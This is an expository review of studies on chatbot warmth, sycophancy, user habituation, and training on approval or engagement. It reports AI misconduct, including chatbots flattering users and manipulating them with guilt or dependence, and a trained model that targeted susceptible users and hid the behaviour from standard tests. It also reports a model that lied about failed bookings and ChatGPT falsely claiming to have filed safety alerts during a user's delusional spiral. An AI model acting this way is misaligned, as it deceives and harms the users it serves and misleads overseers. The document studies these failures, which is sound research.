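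This explanation is speculative, because the British trial didn't separate warmth from agreement. On standard tests for sycophancy, Kirk and colleagues' model scored 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 and 89 percent at 1.5. People with the warm versions therefore probably got more agreement too, and the appeal still faded. A trial that varied warmth and agreement independently, on the same schedule and with the same questions, could show whether the explanation is correct.

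### When people are free to stop

Participants in both trials earned money for taking part, so neither trial shows whether a bored user would have left. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing New York Times word games. Four weeks after the trial, when the payments had ended, they asked who had carried on.

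For most people assigned to a companion chatbot, three weeks of daily use did not create a lasting habit. Only 22 percent of the chatbot group used Replika again afterward, while 62 percent of the games group played the games again. Six of the 65 respondents in the chatbot group were still using it, compared with 26 of 65 in the games group. The games had the advantage of offering a new puzzle each day at about the same intensity, which is novelty without escalation.

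The result also shows why intentions are a weak substitute for behavior. In the British trial, people who had used warm versions expected to seek more AI companionship, but nobody recorded whether they did. Both results can be true, since a rise of a few points in intention might change the behavior of very few people.

Earlier trials also had mixed results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 trial in which 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Over time, the participants found Mitsuku less attractive as a companion and told it less about themselves. In a five-week trial from 2025, people who used newer chatbots for social and emotional conversations became more attached to them, though not more dependent. Mitsuku was a much simpler program than a modern language model, so people may have tired of its limitations rather than its friendliness.

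People who choose a companion chatbot for themselves seem more likely to stay. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed existing users twice. Among the 439 who answered the second time, social use of chatbots generally persisted. Those who had used a chatbot more intensively at first had about twice the odds of continuing, but using it for companionship or confiding in it did not predict who would continue. The survey can't show that heavy use causes people to stay, because people who enjoy a chatbot most will both use it more and keep it longer. It also left out people who had quit before it began.

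A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT had similar results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a detectable effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four.

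The engaging voice was a stronger stimulus than the neutral one, so this result is no evidence that a stronger stimulus makes people dependent within a month. But the researchers measured the effects on people's lives rather than their enjoyment, so they could have missed a decline in the voice's appeal. The link with heavy use could run in either direction. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study that suggests it runs in both, with lonely people seeking companionship from chatbots and then becoming lonelier.

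Averages can also hide a small group of very attached users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations. Most users kept to neutral or practical matters, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. A system that learns from each person separately could treat this group very differently from the average user, and the trials described here would provide little evidence about that difference.

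### How far fading appeal could push a system

Developers often train models on ratings of brief interactions. Ratings from first conversations would overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, whereas a score based on the same users' ratings over several weeks would reflect the decline in its appeal. Attachment that builds up over time may also not show in a single session. In the British trial, the dose affected whether people said goodbye only among those who had used the chatbot for a month.

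Counts of visits may also miss a decline in enjoyment if users keep wanting to use the chatbot after they have come to like it less. The same could happen if the chatbot makes human company less satisfying, because users with less attractive alternatives will put up with a duller chatbot. But if most users drift away, as they did from Replika, return visits will fall and the reward will favor a change in the system's behavior.

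Even if a system detected the decline in appeal, greater warmth would be a risky remedy. Suppose a chatbot at the most appealing dose, 0.5, loses 3 points of appeal in a month. Doubling the dose would probably reduce its appeal further, judging by the people who had a dose of 1 from the beginning. A system that tried this would learn to avoid it. It could instead vary its style, encourage breaks or become more useful, since helpfulness declined less than appeal.

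People might respond better to strong warmth if they reached it gradually than if they met it on the first day. The British trial didn't test this, because each person stayed at one dose throughout. The peak at a moderate dose fits the gradual climb described earlier, in which the most appealing level rises with what people are used to. But it would also appear if people have a fixed limit to how much warmth they want from a machine.

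There is some evidence for a fixed limit. Kirk and colleagues conclude that excessive warmth backfires, especially over longer periods, whereas people should have come to like the warmest version over the month if they disliked it only because it was unfamiliar. However, they assumed in their statistical model that the effect of time changes in proportion to the dose, so the model can't show whether ratings of the warmest version changed differently over time from ratings of the moderate one.

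None of the trials gradually raised the dose for the same person. Researchers could do this easily with steering vectors by changing λ a little each day. They could keep one group at 0.25 for two months, raise a second from 0.25 to 0.75 in small steps, and move a third from 0.25 to 0.75 all at once halfway through. If people's standards rise with experience, the second group's ratings should stay steady while the first group's decline, and the second group should like a dose of 0.75 more than the third group does at first. If people's limit is fixed, the second group's ratings should start to fall once the dose passes about 0.5, however slowly it rises.

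## What happens when chatbots are trained on user approval or engagement

In the trials above, each chatbot's warmth or agreement stayed fixed while its users' reactions changed. Training instead changes the chatbot to suit people's reactions. Several companies and research teams have published results from this kind of training, and flattery often increased. The increase alone does not show whether it happened because earlier flattery had stopped working.

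### From ratings to a reward

In the most common method, a chatbot writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a number r. It expects a person to prefer reply A to reply B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so a reply with a 1-point lead should win 73 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher rewards, without letting it drift too far from its starting point.

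Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on human feedback can make a chatbot more sycophantic. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In an invented example, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more reward than correcting. Agreement then rises to 54 percent with β = 1, 76 percent with β = 2 and 90 percent with β = 3. Sycophancy can therefore keep increasing as training gets stronger, without any habituation or change in the raters' tastes.

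The effect depends on which replies the reward model favors. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

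They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, a penalty on agreeing replies. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point keeps agreement at 30 percent. In practice, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief. Users who give feedback are always rating replies to their own messages.

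### What a score for a single reply leaves out

Real users, unlike hired raters, can tire of a chatbot's compliments, but a reward model trained on their ratings may not reflect this. Suppose newcomers rate a warm reply 80 out of 100 and people in their third month rate it 60. If the two groups are the same size and the model's input doesn't show which group a user belongs to, it learns to predict a score of 70 for everyone.

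The chatbot may have the same limitation. If its input contains nothing from earlier sessions, it will answer a given message the same way on a user's first day and on her hundredth. It can become warmer towards her only within a conversation, or when the developer replaces it with a warmer version. A chatbot with memory across sessions could treat her differently as the weeks pass.

Repeated ratings from the same person would show fading interest directly, and return visits would show it once people got bored enough to stay away. Other signs of interest can mislead. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion chatbot called PAIR for 14 days. Their opening messages got about 3.4 percent shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks, but their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the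 second. A company that tracked only message length might think that users were losing interest, when they may have learned that they could write less.

Some harms also appear only over a series of replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from facing the truth, but no rating of a single reply will penalize it.

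Anderson and colleagues suggest three alternatives, from cheapest to most expensive. A developer could score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. It could train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part. Or it could follow up with users and favor whole conversations that led to less regret. Only the last requires waiting to see what happens to each user, so it is the most likely to detect habituation.

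### Choosing replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers kept the same chatbot but had it write four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one to send. They trained the reward model on users' behavior, such as whether people kept talking or pressed a button to get a different reply.

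The table shows the results of a 30-day test on new users, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70 percent longer. But the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so the choice between rewarding length and rewarding retention matters even before users become habituated.

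The gain in retention grew over the 30 days. It should have shrunk if people had tired of the selected replies especially quickly. This is only modest evidence that they did not, because people can keep returning to something they enjoy less.

Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on star ratings. Selecting replies likely to get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened them by only 1.2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the highest-rated ones, which gives little support to the idea that users needed ever stronger replies to stay.

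### Training on heart reactions

Meta has trained versions of its Meta AI assistant on the hearts that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They then trained three versions of the assistant, each giving hearts a different weight alongside helpfulness and safety.

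| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This is direct evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot warmer and that users respond to the warmth.

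People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the version trained most heavily on hearts learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding a system for approval may therefore shorten conversations, while rewarding it for conversation length would encourage longer ones.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. But satisfied users may simply give more hearts and also return more often. Han and colleagues caution that retention itself is much harder to predict from particular replies. The test counted hearts across all users and didn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether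 someone who loved the bubbly tone in the first week still loved it in the fourth.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed public record of a company testing successive chatbot versions comes from Meta, whose chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger play characters that users create. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *CharacterFlywheel* that they aimed to increase engagement. They built 15 versions, collecting new conversations and ratings after each one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in seven-day tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4 percent in how much they used them.

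The share of the chatbots' replies with positive sentiment also rose, from about 45 percent to 60 percent over the 15 versions. Like the rising warmth of chatbots on the market, this could reflect either habituation or a gradual move toward a tone that users had always preferred. Seven-day tests can't distinguish between these explanations, and their results may also include a novelty effect.

Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 increased how much people used the chatbot by 18.2 percent, but version 12 reduced it by 2.9 percent, and the team then cut back on emojis. If users had got used to the livelier style of version 11, another lively version should have done well. However, version 12's problems went beyond emojis. Its replies won 70.7 percent of comparisons when scored with a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 percent when scored with one trained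 on internal data. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the first reward model, and they now aim for win rates of about 60 percent.

Emoji use can also increase without being rewarded. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might wrongly conclude that users had wanted more emojis.

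Nie and colleagues also found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. A reward model trained on these reactions learned to favor flattery, so the researchers used the model only to help choose training examples and didn't train the chatbot directly to maximize its score.

The team's remedy for stale language was closer to variety than to escalation. The chatbots overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and raters regularly marked replies that repeated a stock pattern. The team filtered such phrases out of the training data, which reduced their use in live conversations by 60 percent. As with Duolingo's reminders, people noticed and corrected the repetition.

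### Manipulation of susceptible users

Researchers can use simulated users to study harms that would be unethical to test on real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, training made thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely.

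The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered four situations. Some users were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and wanted encouragement. Others were unsure whether to try something risky, wanted to book a trip, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to agree with extreme political views. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and punished the chatbot for admitting it.

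Williams and colleagues then had most of the users who wanted encouragement give sensible feedback. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from clues in their background, encouraged only them, and treated the rest appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Two remedies had limited success:

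- Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

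The chatbot's behavior became more extreme from round to round as training moved it towards behavior the simulated users would have rewarded from the beginning. These users had fixed tastes and no history with the chatbot, so the apparent escalation couldn't have come from their tiring of milder replies.

The 2 percent result still matters for habituation because a chatbot that can identify susceptible users from a few clues might also be able to identify bored ones and learn to treat them differently from newcomers.

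### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

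Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. None of those evaluations measured sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

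OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This comes close to describing the problem with momentary scores. But neither account contains data on whether people who liked the flattery at first grew tired of it. The complaints may have come from people who disliked it immediately. The update also increased flattery only once, rather than repeatedly as each increase wore off.

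### What companies say they optimize for

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. In August it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

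A company that measures return visits has less reason to drag out conversations than one that measures time spent. Return visits also fall when people enjoy a chatbot less and leave, but not when they enjoy it less and keep coming back. OpenAI reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth and describes plans to earn money from advertising. Advertising gives a company another reason to want frequent use, regardless of what its training rewards.

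In their account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues define success as engagement. But they trained the chatbots one reply at a time, mainly on trained raters' judgments, and used engagement to decide which versions to release. A company's stated goal may therefore differ from the score used in training, and users' habituation could affect one without affecting the other.

### An experiment with users who habituate

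These studies give good evidence that training on approval can increase flattery. To show that flattery increases because users have become used to earlier flattery, researchers would need to compare users who habituate with otherwise identical users who don't. No published training study seems to have done this.

Simulated users would make the comparison possible. Suppose each one has 21 sessions with a chatbot and rates each session by the formula

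100 − (x − r − 20)²/4

where x is the warmth of the chatbot's replies on a scale from 0 to 100 and r is the user's adaptation level. Adapting users follow the earlier example of a gradual climb: r starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards x after each session, and they like a warmth of r + 20 best. For steady users, r stays at 0.

Three ways of training would give different results, if each finds the warmth that earns the best rating for the next session.

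| Source of the ratings | With steady users | With adapting users |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters who are new to the chatbot | 20 | 20 |
| Users, with a chatbot that has no memory | 20 | The same for everyone, but rising with each version: 20, 35, 47, 56 and on towards 85 |
| Users, with a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions | 20 | Rises from 20 to 100 over each user's 21 sessions |

The chatbot without memory must use one level of warmth for both newcomers and regulars. The best level is 20 points above their average adaptation level. If the current version has a warmth of 20, that average is about 15 over the 21 sessions, so the next version moves to 35. Its users get used to 35, which makes a still warmer version look better, and so on. This happens even though each version gets new users who start at 0. A company could therefore make each version warmer than the last while no version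 becomes warmer towards any particular user.

Researchers would have to measure both kinds of increase, which they could do by stopping the training at several points and having each frozen version talk to new simulated users for 21 sessions. A rise in flattery within those sessions would show that the chatbot adjusts to the user. A rise from one version to the next would be evidence of habituation only if it was larger with users who adapt than with users who don't, since stronger training can increase flattery with both.

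A third group could consist of users who always prefer a warmth of 20 but whose ratings fall with each session, whatever the chatbot does. If the chatbot also became warmer towards them, it would be reacting to falling ratings in general or to the length of the relationship, not to the benefit of more warmth.

The simulated users would need careful design. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that language models playing users are more sycophantic than real people from their first response, and that their sycophancy grows faster. A chatbot that copies their style could become more flattering for that reason alone. It would be safer to calculate the ratings with a formula, as above, and to use the same written messages for all three groups.

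Training on whole histories of use would be harder. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), which trains a chatbot for long conversations using a simulated user, warns that chatbots may learn to prolong conversations with pointless repeated questions. Researchers could start by rewarding single sessions with a chatbot that has memory, which is enough to produce escalation in the example.

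A positive result would show that ordinary training can produce escalation when users' standards rise in this way. Measuring whether real users' standards rise, and how fast, would require trials that gradually increase the chatbot's warmth for the same people.

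## Whether flattery and drama build up in long conversations

A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can still change its behavior during a conversation, because everything written so far is part of its input. A compliment in its tenth reply can therefore depend on how the user reacted to the first nine. If flattery and drama grow as a conversation goes on, possible reasons include habituation, pressure from the user, and imitation of the user's excitement.

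### Failures after the first reply

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in conversations with five user messages and five replies. A separate language model played the user and adapted its messages to the chatbot's replies. In 390 scenarios the user tried to draw out sycophancy. In one example, a team lead is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants the chatbot to take his side, though he has no evidence. The other 110 scenarios tested for the opposite fault, in which a chatbot ignores or distorts feelings that it should acknowledge.

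Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 4 by its worst moment, and a score of 2 or more counted as a failure. With ordinary instructions, failure rates on the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that a test model had failed.

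For each failed conversation, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Of these sentences, 94 percent came after the first of the five replies, but an even spread would put 80 percent there, so the shares for each reply are more informative.

| Reply | Share of clearest failures | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 20% |
| Second | 17% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |
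| Fourth | 26% | 20% |
| Fifth | 31% | 20% |

The first reply is a special case, since a chatbot can't abandon a position before it has taken one. But the share also nearly doubled between the second reply and the fifth. Failures became more serious as well, with 14 percent of those in the first reply scoring 3 or 4, compared with 28 to 31 percent in the last three replies.

Sycophancy grew in these conversations, but so did the pressure, because the simulated users followed plans that raised the stakes or pressed harder from the second message on. The 110 other scenarios offer a rough comparison, because they were just as long but had no sustained pressure. In those scenarios, 34 percent of the clearest failures came in the first reply and 20 percent in the fifth. Length alone doesn't seem to make every kind of failure more common towards the end, although this comparison rests on only 56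 failures, and coldness is a different behavior from flattery.

The chatbots failed 48.6 percent of the scenarios in which the user was supposed to press repeatedly, only slightly more than the 46.5 percent they failed when the user was supposed to accept correction. Mild pressure may be enough to make them fail, or the simulated users may have pressed about equally hard in both kinds of scenario.

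Most of the failures also involved something other than growing praise. The most common, in 33 percent of the sycophancy scenarios, was dropping a sound position because the user insisted. Praise or blame that went beyond the facts appeared in 16 percent.

### Instructions that replace flattery with coldness

Pulipaka and colleagues then repeated the test with instructions that put accuracy first. The instructions told the chatbot to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, and to note feelings only as the user had reported them. Sycophancy fell and coldness rose in all eight models. The table shows the share of scenarios failed by the five models whose rise in coldness was statistically significant.

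| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary instructions | Sycophancy, accuracy first | Coldness, ordinary instructions | Coldness, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |

A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. In the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more and coldness did not increase. The researchers had tuned this set to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

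A developer can therefore prevent much of the build-up with a page of text, so it is probably not an unavoidable result of long conversations. But the failures that remained under the accuracy instructions came just as late as before, with 6 percent of them in the first reply and 33 percent in the fifth. Five replies are also too few to show whether such instructions become less effective after fifty.

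### Other measurements of change

Findings differ on whether models become more sycophantic over multiple turns. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 6.99 percent of models' responses in multi-turn medical conversations, compared with 2.53 percent in single-turn ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that several turns of pressure made sycophancy in the models' reasoning less common on every dataset but one.

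The strength of the pressure matters even when the length of the conversation stays the same. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then sent one follow-up message. Asking whether the model was sure changed 4 to 11 percent of its answers, while openly disagreeing changed 15 to 34 percent. Under open disagreement, the models abandoned a correct answer about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

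Some models agree with the user so early that their agreement has little room to grow. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' stated opinions over five turns in 289 conversations. When the user asked directly for the model's opinion, the model moved towards the user's side in 51 percent of the conversations in which the user took a side. With indirect probing, the figure was 36 percent, because models often conceded the user's arguments in the first turn. Measuring only the growth in agreement would therefore make models seem less sycophantic under indirect probing.

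In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring drama. They ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o as the user, and had a language model score 15 kinds of manipulation. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent appeared mainly in the later turns. One of the two kinds of sycophancy they scored was more common in the early turns.

This order differs from the one in FIGS, where sycophancy peaked at the end. The tests put different demands on the chatbot, since users in the first test tried to win a concession, while those in the second asked follow-up questions, raised doubts or expressed feelings. The judge in the second test also scored the models' private reasoning together with their replies, so the score could rise without the replies becoming more dramatic.

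### The Allan Brooks transcripts

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a conversation much longer than five replies. In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT over about 300 hours. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential.

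ChatGPT's claims came to cover much more than mathematics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It also presented supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

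The clearest step-by-step escalation came after Brooks had stopped believing all this. He told ChatGPT to report what had happened to OpenAI, and it replied that it would send the conversation for review. When he doubted this, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it described multiple critical flags and a human review of a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a review or see whether any alerts existed.

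Each of these claims was bigger than the last, and each followed a question from Brooks. ChatGPT may have been giving him what he asked for or matching his alarm. It may also have been trying to keep a user who was about to leave, though the exchange can be explained without that motive.

Adler also ran the transcripts through automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed in its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and more than 90 percent for affirming that Brooks was unique. The MIT Media Lab cautions that the classifiers used in that research are imperfect.

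These figures show frequent flattery more clearly than escalation. An average of 85 percent could come from a steady 85 percent or from a rise from 70 to 100. The labels also record whether a message affirms the user's uniqueness, but not how strongly. A message that calls Brooks's question unusual and one that calls him the savior of the world could both receive the label. To measure escalation, someone would have to rate how strongly each message affirms the user's uniqueness, without knowing the message's date, then check whether the ratings rose over time.

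### What one case can show

In the Brooks transcripts, a widely used chatbot sustained grandiose claims for weeks with a man who had no known mental illness. We can't tell from them how often this happens, or what would have happened if he had written differently. Chance has a large effect even in short tests. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the same sycophancy scenario twice with the same chatbot, one run passed and the other failed 29 percent of the time.

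Other records suggest that heavy flattery is typical of such cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the researchers selected people who reported harm, so the logs can't show how often flattery leads to delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations more generally, found severe potential for undermining users' judgment or independence in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

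Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send and receive them. If a company rewarded its chatbot for long conversations, training could favor these messages in either case, because they would occur in the conversations that scored well.

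Brooks broke free of his delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not been part of the earlier million words of conversation, so it had no shared story to continue. It was also a different model, and models differ in how they respond to delusions. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions of a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT pulled back.

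### Three explanations and what they predict

A chatbot could become more flattering or dramatic because it follows the tone of the conversation. Language models learn to continue text, and an excited exchange is usually followed by another excited message. If the user answers warmth with more warmth, each can intensify the other's tone even if the user isn't bored.

The user may also ask for a stronger response. Someone who shares a poem, rejects a mild compliment and asks whether the poem is good enough to publish is pushing for higher praise, and a chatbot that tends to give in will supply it. How excited a user sounds does not reliably show whether they are asking for more.

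The habituation explanation is that training taught the chatbot to make its replies more intense when a user's interest drops. If more intense replies regained bored users' interest during training, the chatbot could have learned to respond that way to short or unenthusiastic messages.

The three explanations differ most clearly when the user's replies grow shorter or cooler.

| Explanation | User writes excitedly but requests nothing | User asks for stronger praise in a flat tone | User's replies grow shorter or cooler |
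|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot follows the tone | Rises | Stays level or falls | Falls |
| The user asks for more | Stays level | Rises | Stops rising |
| Training taught it to counter fading interest | Little need to rise | May rise, if the request signals disappointment | Rises |

Researchers could check these predictions by copying a conversation at one point and continuing each copy with a different user message. The copies would share a history, so any difference in the next reply would come from the new message. Researchers should vary length and warmth separately, because a short message can still be affectionate. The trial of the companion chatbot PAIR also showed that short messages don't always mean boredom.

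A chatbot that responds to an unenthusiastic message by switching from compliments to questions about the user's day is seeking novelty rather than escalating. To attribute escalation to training, researchers would also need to compare the chatbot with the same model before it was trained on engagement or approval.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Pressure from the user is the explanation with the best evidence. In Jittham's experiment, open disagreement changed many more answers than a neutral question did in a conversation of the same length. The simulated users in FIGS pushed for a particular conclusion, and the chatbots' most common failure was to give in. Brooks's questions about the supposed report had a similar effect. However, this evidence mostly concerns agreement, and it does less to explain why a chatbot would become more affectionate or dramatic without being asked.

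Copying the conversation's tone is a plausible explanation for that kind of change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured a shift from debate to friendliness over about 20 turns. Between the first few turns and the last few, the average agreement score rose from 0.279 to 0.688 and the average positivity score rose from 0.156 to 0.479. These averages can't show which speaker led the change. The rise in emojis in Meta's social chatbots, which happened even without a reward for emojis, is better evidence of copying.

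No direct evidence supports the third explanation, and the tests described here are poorly suited to finding any. Users who argue or ask follow-up questions are still interested, and neither Pulipaka and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues built their tests around a user who gradually loses interest. A chatbot that had learned to escalate when users get bored could therefore have gone undetected in both.

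There is evidence that a chatbot can use emotional pressure to keep a user engaged if it has that goal. Yue and colleagues instructed two models to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, scores on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail. With GPT-5.4, the instructions hardly changed how well the simulated user resisted manipulation. The goals came from written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training on engagement would produce the same behavior.

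Farewells are useful to study because they are the clearest sign that a user is about to stop. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that companion apps often replied to them with emotionally loaded messages, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These replies could keep people in the conversation longer, but they also made people angry.

The third explanation predicts pleading at a farewell, but the pleading has other possible causes. A chatbot playing a clingy character would plead at that point in a story, whatever its developer had rewarded. Users may also say goodbye without having lost interest, for example because they need to sleep. The replies would be better evidence of learned escalation if they were more intense than the same chatbot's earlier messages, and if the intensity also rose when users lost interest but stayed in the conversation.

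How a chatbot learns to respond to a farewell probably depends on what its training rewards. Rewarding heart reactions made Meta's assistant say goodbye too early. Rewarding further messages would instead favor replies that keep the user typing. If the chatbot made the user feel guilty for leaving, an angry answer would count as much as a fond one.
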